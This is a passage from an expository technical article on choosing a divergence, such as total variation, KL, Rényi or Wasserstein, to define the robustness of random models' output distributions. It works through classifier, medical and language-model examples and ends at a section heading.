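# Choosing a divergence to define the robustness of a model's output distribution

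## What it means for a model's output distribution to be robust

In machine learning, a model is robust if small changes to its input cause only small changes in its output. Interest in robustness grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Robustness is easy to state for a model that always gives the same output for the same input, because the output either changes or stays the same. Many models are random, however, and may give different outputs when run twice on the same input. A difference between one run before the alteration and one run after it therefore doesn't show that the alteration had an effect. Instead, one has to compare the probabilities of the outputs before and after, using a divergence, which is a number that expresses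 how far apart two probability distributions are. Statisticians have many divergences, and they do not all rank pairs of distributions in the same order.

### From one input to a distribution over outputs

*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) describes a random model as a probabilistic mapping, which is a function M that takes each input x to a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outputs. The model's answer is a sample from M(x). M(x) is the model's output distribution at the single input x, not the frequency of each answer across a dataset.

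The simplest example is an image classifier that adds fresh random noise to the pixels before every run. If h is an ordinary classifier, which gives one label per picture, the noisy model returns h(x + n) for a picture x and noise n. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) study this construction in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, using Gaussian noise added deliberately as a defence against attack. If, over many runs on one photograph, 80% of the answers are "cat", 15% are "dog" and 5% are "fox", the output distribution for that photograph is P = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05).

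A language model needs no added noise. It writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the text so far, and a sampling routine draws one of them. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before the model samples each token. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce many different answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore treat a language model as a map from prompts to distributions over texts. They warn against the common practice of comparing one answer to the original prompt with one answer to a changed prompt,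 because any difference could come from sampling alone.

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so its output distribution puts all the probability on a single answer. Such a distribution is a Dirac measure. Every deterministic model has output distributions of this kind, so a definition of robustness for distributions also covers deterministic models.

### The (α, ε) definition

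In their 2021 paper Pinot and colleagues call a randomized classifier m (α, ε)-robust with respect to a divergence D if, for every input x and every perturbation τ,

‖τ‖ ≤ α implies D(m(x), m(x + τ)) ≤ ε.

Here ‖τ‖ is the size of the perturbation. For images, it is usually either the largest change to any one pixel value or the Euclidean length of the vector of changes. α is the largest perturbation the attacker can make, and ε is the largest change in the output distribution that we tolerate.

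This condition doesn't depend on the correct labels, so a model that ignores its input and answers at random is useless but still (α, 0)-robust for every α. Pinot and colleagues left accuracy out deliberately. If m(x) gives the right label with high probability and m(x + τ) is close to m(x), then m(x + τ) does too, so one can check stability before deployment without knowing the true labels.

The condition is hard to meet at every input. If a deterministic classifier gives at least two labels on a connected space of inputs, there is a boundary between labels with inputs on either side that are arbitrarily close together. Across that boundary, the output distribution jumps from certainty of one label to certainty of another. The classifier therefore can't meet the condition for any ε that rules out a complete change of label, however well it performs on real photographs. A noisy classifier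 can, because its probabilities change gradually as the input crosses the boundary.

The 2019 definition by Pinot and colleagues is weaker because it allows the model to fail on some inputs. A model is (α, ε, γ)-robust if the probability is at most γ that an input x, drawn from the data distribution, has a perturbation τ of size at most α for which D(M(x + τ), M(x)) exceeds ε. With γ = 0.02, for instance, the model may fail on up to 2% of inputs. Setting γ to zero gives the 2021 condition, except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

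A smaller difference between the definitions is the order in which they compare the two distributions, which matters if the divergence is asymmetric. The 2021 condition covers all inputs, so it compares every pair of neighbouring inputs in both orders, and ε has to bound the larger of the two values. In the 2019 version, x is a data point but x + τ need not be one, and the output distribution at x + τ always comes first. Anyone comparing values of ε across papers should check the order.

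This form of definition is closely related to differential privacy, which limits how much the output distribution of a computation on a database may change when one person's record changes. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) observed in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* that both notions bound the change in a random output when the input changes slightly, so results proved for one can carry over to the other. The connection relies on a variant of differential privacy that uses the Rényi divergence, which helps explain why that divergence is so prominent in work on robustness.

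This definition is incomplete until D is chosen. The choice sets the scale of ε, since dividing a divergence by a thousand would make every model look a thousand times more robust. It also affects which models can count as robust. Pinot and colleagues mention the trivial distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 otherwise. Under this distance, with any ε below 1, the output distribution must stay exactly the same under a small perturbation. On a connected space, any input can be reached from any other in small steps, so only models that ignore their input would qualify.

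Work on language models also leaves the choice of divergence open. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives nearly the same definition for a single prompt, with ε for the size of the input change and δ for the bound on the output, but does not specify D. Rauba and colleagues define a model's sensitivity through "a non-negative discrepancy measure", without specifying which one. In their experiments they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL, and apply it to similarity scores between answers rather than to the answers' probabilities.

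### Four divergences on one example

Suppose an attacker alters the photograph slightly, and the model's output distribution over "cat", "dog" and "fox" moves from P = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to Q = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). How large is this change?

Total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event. For a list of possible outputs, Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give the equivalent formula

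TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

In the example, TV is ½ (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10. The event "the answer is cat" attains this distance, with probability 0.80 under P and 0.70 under Q. TV always lies between 0 and 1. Some papers, including *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), omit the factor of one half, which makes the distance in this example 0.20.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) gives an example in which a paraphrase moves a language model's output distribution by 0.01 in TV and a negation moves it by 0.65. The second figure means that the probability of some set of answers changes by 65 percentage points. This change is desirable, because inserting "not" changes the meaning a lot even though the edit is small. For text, then, choosing which perturbations count as small needs as much care as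 choosing D.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios of probabilities instead of differences. It is the average logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ over outputs drawn from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For the photograph, the terms of KL(P‖Q) are 0.80 ln(0.80/0.70) ≈ 0.107 for "cat", 0.15 ln(0.15/0.25) ≈ −0.077 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", which add up to about 0.030. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.034. KL is not a metric because it is not symmetric, as these two values show, and does not obey the triangle inequality.

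The Rényi divergence is a family with a parameter β, its order, that sets how heavily large ratios count. For β above 0 and different from 1, van Erven and Harremoës write it (with another letter for the order) as

Dᵦ(P‖Q) = 1/(β − 1) · ln Σᵢ pᵢ^β qᵢ^(1−β).

The formula is undefined at β = 1, so the divergence there is taken as the limit, which is KL. At β = ∞ the divergence depends only on the largest ratio and equals ln maxᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ). The divergence never decreases as β rises. For P against Q, it is 0.030 at order 1, 0.053 at order 2 and 0.134 at order ∞, where the largest ratio is 0.80/0.70. For Q against P, the largest ratio is 0.25/0.15, for "dog", and the divergence of order ∞ is 0.511. The choice of order and direction can therefore change the reported figure more than tenfold for the same two distributions.

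The Wasserstein distance treats probability as material to be moved about, at a price. Let s(i, j) be the distance between outputs i and j, and let π(i, j) be the amount of probability that goes from i to j. Then

W(P, Q) = min over π of Σᵢⱼ π(i, j) s(i, j),

where the amounts leaving each output i must add up to pᵢ and the amounts arriving at each j must add up to qⱼ. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, set it out in this form, as a linear program. Somebody has to supply the distances s. If any two different labels lie at distance 1, the cheapest plan for the photograph shifts 0.10 of probability from "cat" to "dog" and leaves the rest where it is, at a total cost of 0.10. With this 0–1 distance Wasserstein always equals TV, which is itself a transport cost in disguise.

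A third distribution shows that these figures measure different quantities, not one quantity in different units. Suppose another perturbation of the same photograph gives R = (0.85, 0.15, 0), so that all of the probability of "fox" moves to "cat".

| Divergence | P against Q | Q against P | P against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein, 0–1 distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
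| KL | 0.030 | 0.034 | ∞ |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.053 | 0.076 | ∞ |
| Rényi, order ∞ | 0.134 | 0.511 | ∞ |

The move to R is half as large as the move to Q in TV, but it is infinitely large in KL, because P gives "fox" a positive probability and R gives it none, and a positive number divided by zero counts as infinity. A model that moves from P to R therefore passes the test at ε = 0.05 in TV and fails it at every finite ε in KL. Whether the model should fail depends on whether it matters that an answer that had 5% probability has become impossible.

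Zeros of this kind also matter in distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to perform well on the worst data distribution in some neighbourhood of the observed one. The uncertain distribution in DRO is that of the data, whereas output robustness concerns the model's answers to one input. DRO still needs a divergence to define the neighbourhood, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which applies DRO to language models, lists Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared as options. The neighbourhood is usually centred on the empirical distribution, which spreads all probability over the examples in a finite sample. Any distribution at a finite KL divergence from it must give probability zero to everything outside the sample, as *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) proves. A KL neighbourhood therefore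 only reweights the sampled examples, while a Wasserstein neighbourhood also contains distributions that move them. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) traces the exclusion to convex functions that grow faster than linearly, as those that define KL and chi-squared do. The function that defines TV does not, so a TV neighbourhood includes distributions that put a little probability anywhere outside the sample. The exclusion is a serious defect when defending against adversarial examples, because these are inputs that were not in the sample. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, use hybrids that both move and reweight the examples.

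### Coherence, strength and computational tractability

Gibbs and Su suggested choosing a metric based on whether it has an interpretation that suits the problem, whether it has important theoretical properties, and whether useful techniques exist for bounding it. For robustness, Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2019 that coherence, strength and computational tractability should govern the choice.

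Pinot and colleagues call a divergence coherent "if it naturally fits the task at hand". In their example, the trivial distance suits classification, where two labels are either the same or different, but not regression, where two numerical predictions can be nearly the same. The trivial distance between whole distributions is too coarse for random models. It is 1 for P and Q and would still be 1 if they differed only in the tenth decimal place. It is also hard to evaluate from sampled outputs alone. They therefore regard TV as the coherent choice for randomized classifiers. TV equals the trivial distance for deterministic models and can take values between 0 and 1 for random ones.

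Of the three criteria, only strength has a precise meaning, which comes from a short lemma. Suppose that, for some non-decreasing function φ, d₁(μ₁, μ₂) ≤ φ(d₂(μ₁, μ₂)) for all pairs of distributions. Then any model that is (α, ε, γ)-robust in d₂ is (α, φ(ε), γ)-robust in d₁. We then say that d₂ dominates d₁, and a divergence is strong if it dominates many others. The lemma does not require φ(ε) to shrink towards zero as ε does, but the guarantee is useful only if it does. Without that condition, every divergence dominates TV, because TV never exceeds 1 and φ can be constant at 1.

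Pinot and colleagues do not formally define tractability, but they object that TV "suffers from a high computational complexity". TV is easy to compute for the three labels above, but it becomes difficult when nobody can write the probabilities down, as with noise that has passed through the layers of a neural network. For the Rényi divergence, they could use existing formulas for the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

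In 2019 they concluded that Rényi divergence is "a measure of choice" because it is tractable for the noise they want to add and because a small Rényi divergence forces a small TV distance, so a guarantee proved in Rényi also gives one in TV. They do not claim that Rényi describes classification errors better than TV does. As the last column of the table shows, a model can be perfectly acceptable in TV and have no finite Rényi guarantee of order 1 or above. Requiring the stronger guarantee may therefore rule out models that are good enough for the task.

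By 2021 Pinot and colleagues had become more cautious. They still used TV and Rényi, arguing that these cover a wide range of other definitions and suit both theoretical analysis and practical use, but wrote that whether the two are more appropriate than other divergences "remains open". Their reasons concern strength and tractability. On coherence, the case for TV is that the paper's classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels and one wrong label is as wrong as another, which is not generally true of numbers or sentences.

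## Matching the divergence to labels, numbers and text

A model that examines hospital scans could return the name of a disease, a severity grade from 1 to 5, the width of a tumour in centimetres, or a written report. Confusing two diseases is a different kind of mistake from misjudging a width by a millimetre, and two reports can mean the same thing even if most of their words differ. Pinot and colleagues ask for a coherent divergence, one that fits the task, but offer no method for finding it. A workable method is to decide, in order, what the outputs are, which outputs count as close to one another, and which change in their probabilities would do harm. The answers depend on how people use the model, so the same network may need different divergences for different uses.

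### Labels with no order

Take the classifier that answers "cat", "dog" or "fox". The outputs are labels, no two labels are closer than any other two, and the harm is a wrong answer. With all different labels at distance 1, as before, TV is the cost of the cheapest transport plan. One can read any such plan as a recipe for drawing two answers together: X, the answer to the original photograph, and Y, the answer to the altered one. Such a joint distribution is a coupling, and the cost of the plan is the probability that X and Y differ. Gibbs and Su list this as one of the standard forms of TV:

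TV(P, Q) = min Pr(X ≠ Y),

where the minimum runs over all couplings in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q.

For any event A, P(A) − Q(A) is at most the probability that X falls in A while Y does not, which can't exceed Pr(X ≠ Y). So no coupling can make Pr(X ≠ Y) smaller than TV. A coupling reaches TV exactly if it leaves min(pᵢ, qᵢ) of probability in place on each label i and moves only the surplus. For P = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and Q = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the amount left in place is 0.70 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 moves.

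A TV distance of 0.10 therefore means that one could arrange the model's random draws so that altering the photograph changes the answer in only one run in ten. Independent answers from P and Q differ 40% of the time, but most of that disagreement comes from sampling, since two independent answers to the unaltered photograph already differ 33.5% of the time. The best coupling excludes this sampling disagreement.

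TV also has a direct link to accuracy. Let the ordinary error be the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the data, and let the error under attack be the same average when an attacker picks the worst perturbation of size at most α for each input. "The answer is wrong" is an event. If the model is (α, ε)-robust in TV, the probability of this event rises by at most ε when x becomes x + τ. That holds for every permitted τ, including the worst one, so averaging over the data gives

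error under attack ≤ ordinary error + ε.

Pinot and colleagues proved this in 2021. A classifier that errs on 15% of its answers and is (α, 0.10)-robust in TV errs on at most 25% under attack. They admit that the result is easy to obtain, but they use it to answer earlier work that had presented accuracy and robustness as conflicting goals. For these classifiers, an attack can raise the error rate by at most ε. The goals still conflict, because the noise that makes ε small may raise the ordinary error. They also prove bounds for Rényi divergence, including one in which an attack can multiply the error instead of adding to it.

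The argument works for any loss between 0 and some maximum L, since the average loss then rises by at most Lε. This limit is useful if all mistakes are about equally bad. But if missing a cancer is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, an ε of 0.10 allows the average loss per patient to rise by the equivalent of a hundred false alarms. The bound is still correct, but it is too loose to reassure a hospital. A transport cost with unequal distances between labels would suit this task better, because some label changes matter much more than others.

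Randomized smoothing runs a noisy classifier many times and returns the most frequent label. Users never see an individual draw, so the harm is a change in the top label. A TV bound of ε also covers this case, because no label's probability can change by more than ε. If label a leads label b by more than 2ε at x, a stays ahead after the perturbation, since a has at least p_a − ε and b has at most p_b + ε. The factor of two is necessary because moving ε of probability from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by 2ε, so a lead of exactly 2ε can end in a tie. In the example, "cat" leads "dog" by 0.65, so a perturbation that moves the output distribution by less than 0.325 in TV cannot change the top label.

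### Grades and numbers

Suppose the model returns a severity grade from 1 to 5. One perturbation moves 0.1 of probability from grade 1 to grade 2, and another moves 0.1 from grade 1 to grade 5. TV is 0.1 in both cases. KL and Rényi don't account for the distance between grades either, because their formulas use only the probabilities, not the grades themselves.

If the distance between two grades is their difference, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the first move and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the second. For outputs on a line, Gibbs and Su give a formula that avoids searching over transport plans. The distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a grade at or below each point. In the second case, these functions differ by 0.1 from 1 to 5, so the area is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

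However, the spacing of the grades is a convention and may be a poor guide to harm. If surgeons operate on every patient graded 4 or 5, a move from 3 to 4 matters more than a move from 1 to 3. One could widen the gap between 3 and 4 in the distance s. If only the decision to operate matters, it is simpler to redefine the output as "operate" or "don't operate" and go back to TV. If people trust the order of the grades but not the spacing, they can use the Kolmogorov metric, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. Its drawback is that it gives 0.1 for both of the moves above.

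The difference is clearer for measurements. Suppose a deterministic model estimates the width of a tumour as 3.00 cm, and a small perturbation of the scan changes the estimate to 3.01 cm. Each output distribution puts all its probability on a different number, so TV is 1, its maximum, and KL is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 cm. If the second estimate were 30 cm, TV and KL would be the same, but the Wasserstein distance would be 27 cm. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, make the general point that when two distributions share no outputs, an f-divergence cannot depend on how near those outputs are.

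Random noise in the output reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. If both estimates carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, their TV distance is only about 0.004, but with a standard deviation of 0.001 cm it is almost exactly 1 again. TV measures how easily an observer could tell the two sets of outputs apart, which depends on the model's precision and has little to do with whether a tenth of a millimetre matters to the patient. Rounding to one decimal place doesn't solve the problem either. It turns 3.00 and 3.01 both into 3.0, but it turns 3.04 and 3.06 into 3.0 and 3.1, which have a TV distance of 1.

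The Wasserstein distance can give the same score to a small, guaranteed shift and a large, unlikely one, so it isn't always the right choice for numbers. Gibbs and Su repeat an example in which one distribution always gives 0, while the other gives 0 with probability 1 − 1/n and the number n with probability 1/n. The Wasserstein distance between them is 1 for every n, so a guaranteed shift of 1 unit scores the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shift of 1,000 units. That may be acceptable for a household electricity forecast. For a drug dose, the second change is far worse, and TV ranks the two in the wrong order, giving 1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. Squaring the distances before averaging them would give 1 and 1,000, which is closer to what a doctor would want.

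### Choosing a metric through the losses it controls

These examples suggest working backwards from harm. Write down the loss that matters, and ask which divergence keeps its average from rising. For the Wasserstein distance, the answer comes from a theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. If s is a metric on the outputs, then

W(P, Q) = max over h of | E_P[h] − E_Q[h] |,

where E_P[h] is the average of h over outputs drawn from P, and h ranges over all functions that change by at most 1 for each unit of distance: |h(i) − h(j)| ≤ s(i, j). Mathematicians call such functions 1-Lipschitz.

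Half of the theorem is easy to prove. For any transport plan π and any such h, the difference between the two averages is the sum of π(i, j)(h(i) − h(j)) over all pairs, which is at most the plan's transport cost, the sum of π(i, j)s(i, j). So no h can produce a difference larger than the minimum transport cost. The harder half is proving that some h reaches this minimum. For 3.00 against 3.01, h(y) = y reaches it.

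If a loss changes by at most K per unit of output, its average changes by at most K times the Wasserstein distance. The absolute error of the tumour estimate has K = 1, so a shift of 0.01 cm raises it by at most 0.01 cm. Squared error gets steeper as errors grow, so it has a single K only if the errors have an upper limit B, in which case K = 2B. A loss with a jump has no K. For example, if a hospital operates whenever the estimate exceeds 3.005 cm, a change from 3.00 to 3.01 cm reverses the decision. Any Wasserstein bound above zero allows such a reversal when the estimate is close enough to the threshold.

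Unlike Wasserstein, TV limits the change in every bounded loss, even one that jumps abruptly, but it gives no useful limit for a loss that is unbounded above. Choosing between TV and Wasserstein for numerical outputs is in effect choosing whether to cover losses that jump abruptly or losses that have no upper limit.

The same construction works with other sets of test functions. For a set F, the largest difference |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all f in F defines a distance between P and Q called an integral probability metric (IPM). Sriperumbudur and colleagues show how several familiar metrics arise this way. Their version of TV is twice the one used here, so the first row of the table is rescaled to match.

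| Test functions | Metric | 3.00 against 3.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Any function with values between 0 and 1 | TV | 1 |
| Steps: 1 up to a threshold, 0 beyond it | Kolmogorov | 1 |
| Change of at most 1 per unit of distance | Wasserstein | 0.01 |
| Largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1 | Dudley | about 0.00995 |
| Functions of limited size built from a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two outputs are | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | about 0.01 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 |

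The Dudley metric is a compromise for losses that grow gradually up to a ceiling. If each distribution puts all its probability on one output, and the two outputs are a distance d apart, the metric equals 2d/(2 + d), which is close to d when d is small and approaches 2 as d grows. It gives 0.67 for a guaranteed shift of 1 unit, but only 0.002 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shift of 1,000 units. It therefore suits a user for whom every mistake beyond a certain size is equally bad, but not the doctor with the drug dose.

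A large set F gives a guarantee that covers many losses but is hard for a model to satisfy. If F contains only the actual loss function of one user, the distance equals the change in that user's average loss. That distance is zero for many pairs of distributions that other users would want to tell apart.

KL has no row in the table because there is no group of losses for which it equals the largest change in the average. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that TV is the only f-divergence that is also an IPM, apart from a trivial one that is infinite whenever the two distributions differ. A bound on KL still limits the change in the average of a bounded loss, but only through an inequality that converts it to a bound on TV.

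### Rare harmful outputs

Averages are a poor guide when the harm comes from a very rare output. Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions in one out of a million answers to some prompt, and a slight rewording raises the rate to one in a thousand. A service that produces ten million such answers a day would go from 10 dangerous answers a day to 10,000. The TV distance between the two distributions, counting only "dangerous" and "not dangerous", is about 0.001, so a tester who had set ε at 0.01 would call the model robust.

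KL is hardly better. It is about 0.006 with the new distribution first, because the formula multiplies a large log-ratio, ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, by a probability of 0.001. It is about 0.001 with the old distribution first. Rényi divergence of order ∞ does reflect the change, because it is the largest log-ratio itself, 6.9.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, faced a problem of this form. They wanted to limit the chance that a generative model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. Their definition compares the model with a "safe" model trained without access to that work, and requires that the divergence between the two output distributions be at most k for each prompt. If the divergence is the largest log-ratio, measured in bits, then for any event E

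p(E) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(E).

The proof is to apply the ratio bound to each output in E and add up the results. With k = 3, an event that has probability one in a million under the safe model has probability at most eight in a million under the real one. For robustness, the distribution for the original prompt replaces the safe model. The new distribution then has to be in the numerator of the log-ratio, because the danger is that a harmful output becomes more likely.

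Vyas and colleagues also consider KL, but to get a similar bound they need the log-ratio to stay near its average with high probability. The probability δ that it does not is added to the bound. In the example of the dangerous instructions, the log-ratio is about 10 bits for the dangerous answers and almost zero for the rest, while its average is less than 0.01 bits, so the condition fails. A KL test is thus least reliable when a few outputs change enormously and the others hardly change, which is the case one would want it for.

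A bound on the ratio also has weaknesses, because it is relative to the starting point. If the original prompt already produces a dangerous answer 30% of the time, allowing an eightfold increase gives no protection, and TV would be the better tool. Vyas and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a prompt asks the model to print a text supplied in the prompt. The safe model would print it too, so their condition holds even though the output is a copy. They consider this reasonable because a word processor can do the same.

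*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) identifies a more serious gap. It proves that a model can satisfy the condition and still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the guarantee for a single prompt does not extend to many prompts. Log-ratios add up over independent answers, so if each of twenty answers may be eight times as likely as before, a particular set of twenty may be 8²⁰ times as likely. A definition meant to cover attackers who piece together harmful material from several answers should therefore treat the whole conversation as the output.

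The largest log-ratio is also very strict when applied to every possible output. In the photograph example, a model would fail because the probability of "fox" had risen from zero to 5%. Merging the outputs into "harmful" and "harmless" first avoids this, because probability can then shift between harmless outputs without affecting the result. However, someone has to decide which answers are harmful, and for text that is a substantial task.

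### Exact strings, clusters and embeddings

With text, deciding what counts as a different output is harder than choosing the formula. A model might report "the tumour is benign", "the growth is benign" or "the tumour is malignant". Treated as strings of characters, these are three different outputs, so TV is 1 if a perturbation moves the model from certainty of the first to certainty of either of the others.

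Long answers increase the KL divergence further, because the divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A shift of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, even if every answer conveys the same message. KL can also become infinite under some sampling methods. A language model normally gives every token some probability, but top-k and nucleus sampling set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) observe in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* that KL can then give an infinitely bad score to a good text generator. Exact strings are still the right outputs where wording itself matters, as in a contract clause or a command that a computer will execute.

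A second option is to sort the answers into groups and compare the probabilities of the groups. Grouping by meaning puts the two "benign" reports together and the "malignant" one in a separate group. Grouping can never increase the divergence. Every set of groups is also a set of strings, so TV over groups is at most TV over strings. For KL, Pimentel and colleagues write the string version as the divergence between the groups plus the average divergence between the strings within each group. Neither term can be negative, and the grouped version leaves out the second. Robustness over strings therefore implies robustness over groups, but not the reverse.

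Pimentel and colleagues tested whether the lost term matters when rating text generators. They compared 5,000 human texts with 5,000 texts from each of eight versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They computed an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent it, and grouped the embeddings into 500 clusters. The clusters approximated the string probabilities badly, and the correlation between the two was even negative. Yet each of the five divergences they tried matched human judgements of quality better when computed over clusters, and the choice of divergence mattered much less than the use of clusters.

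Pimentel and colleagues then damaged human texts to find out which changes the clusters fail to capture. Shuffling the words greatly increased the divergences. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and all the cluster-based divergences gave the texts without articles better scores than GPT-2's own writing. They warn that people could exploit such blind spots to get good scores. The experiment used whole collections of texts from models that are now very weak, so its ranking of metrics may not apply to a current model's answers to one prompt. The blind spot is a more general danger, because clusters based on embeddings do not guarantee equal meaning. Two prescriptions that differ only in "5 mg" and "50 mg" could easily land in the same cluster.

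The third option is to keep the answers separate and measure how close they are by the distance between their embeddings. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has to name the animal in a picture of a small cat, choosing from "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". A reference model puts most of its probability on "cat", a second model on "kitten" and a third on "table". KL from the reference is infinite for both other models, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both, but the Wasserstein distance over token embeddings is smaller for the model that favours "kitten".

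Na and colleagues use this distance in training, as a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version while it learns from human feedback. In dialogue experiments with Gemma-2B, a small open model, this penalty led to better answers than penalties based on KL and other f-divergences. This is evidence that distances between tokens carry useful information, although the experiments involved changes to the model, not the prompt. The method also compares one token at a time, so it can't detect when two sentences with different structures mean the same thing.

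The weak point of this approach is the embedding. Words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so the embedding may place "benign" and "malignant" close together. A Wasserstein distance built on such an embedding would then be small even when the diagnosis in the report is reversed. A tester can check for this beforehand by collecting pairs of answers that users must never confuse and measuring how far apart the embedding places them.

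Which changes in the output are harmful also depends on the prompt. Rauba and colleagues expected a model's answers to a medical question to stay much the same when the prompt assigned it different medical professions, but to shift when the prompt assigned it a non-medical role. They had to settle this expectation before they could judge the model by the distance between its answers.

### Whether coherence can decide between candidates

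A sceptic could object that a developer with enough freedom to redefine the outputs, the distances and the harm could call almost any divergence coherent and pick the one that makes the model look best. The objection is fair against the original definition. Its "natural fit" criterion can't settle a disagreement over whether to use TV or Jensen–Shannon for a classifier, since both divergences are symmetric and bounded and neither depends on distances between labels.

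It has less force once the loss is explicit. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, construct a divergence directly from a decision. The user lists the available actions a and a loss ℓ(x, a) for taking action a when the outcome is x. Let H(P) be the smallest average loss that a single action can achieve when outcomes come from P. One version of their divergence is

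D(P, Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½(H(P) + H(Q)).

This is the extra loss from choosing one action for an even mixture of the two distributions instead of a separate action for each. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is positive if and only if P and Q have no best action in common. For particular losses, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the squared MMD, so each of these is coherent for anyone who has the corresponding loss.

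For example, a user might look at the output distribution for a photograph and name one label, with a loss of 1 if it doesn't match the model's next sampled answer. The best choice is "cat" for P, Q and their mixture, with average losses of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. The divergence is the mixture's loss minus the average of the losses for P and Q, which is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, although TV is 0.10. If a stronger perturbation changes Q to (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), the best choice for Q becomes "dog" and the divergence rises to 0.40 − 0.325 = 0.075.

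TV fits users who receive one sampled answer, because any shift in probability changes how often they get a wrong one. For users who see only the top label, the divergence between P and Q should be zero, so TV is not the coherent choice for every classifier, though the remarks of Pinot and colleagues might suggest that it is. The divergence should also be zero if "cat" fell to 0.48 with "dog" at 0.47, even though the slightest further change could reverse the decision. A divergence that fits one decision may therefore give little warning that the decision is close to changing, and may not protect users who have a different decision to make. This is a reason to consider a divergence's strength as well as its coherence.

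One still has to choose the loss. The same difficulty arises in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), whose definition of fairness closely resembles (α, ε)-robustness. A randomized classifier is fair if, for any two people, the distance between their output distributions is no larger than the distance between the people, under a metric of how similar they are for the task. The paper discusses two distances between outputs. TV never exceeds 1, so the metric on people has to fit the same range, with the distance between very different people close to 1. The largest log-ratio in either direction has no upper limit, so very different people can be far apart. The choice of output divergence therefore also depends on the scale used to measure inputs.

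Dwork and colleagues argue that the metric on people should be public and open to debate and revision, though they do not claim that there is a formula for it. They expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The same policy would address much of the sceptic's worry about distances between outputs. A developer who publishes the loss, the distances and the list of harmful outputs before running any tests can't adjust them afterwards to suit the results, and critics can object to a specific entry, such as the distance between "benign" and "malignant".

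For a classifier or a tumour measurement, people can often agree on such a list, and coherence then rules out most candidates. A general-purpose chatbot has too many users and purposes for a single loss, so coherence can exclude only clearly unsuitable choices, such as TV over exact strings for conversational answers, and several reasonable candidates will remain.

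## Which divergences imply which, and what is lost in converting

When several divergences suit the same task, a tester can save work by choosing one whose guarantee implies guarantees for the others. The criterion of strength is based on this idea. Some guarantees weaken much more than others when converted, and some become almost useless.

### The monotonicity lemma

For the 2021 condition, the lemma of Pinot and colleagues reads as follows: if D(P, Q) ≤ f(D′(P, Q)) for every pair of distributions and f is non-decreasing, then a model that is (α, ε)-robust in D′ is (α, f(ε))-robust in D. To prove it, take any input x and any perturbation τ of size at most α. Then

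D(m(x), m(x + τ)) ≤ f(D′(m(x), m(x + τ))) ≤ f(ε).

The first inequality is the assumption. The second holds because D′ is at most ε for these two distributions and f never decreases.

The conversion changes the tolerance but not α. Conversions can also be chained. If D ≤ f(D′) and D′ ≤ g(D″), then D ≤ f(g(D″)). But f must hold for every pair of distributions, so the bound is usually loose for any particular pair, and the looseness accumulates as conversions are chained.

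### Hellinger, chi-squared, separation and maximum divergence

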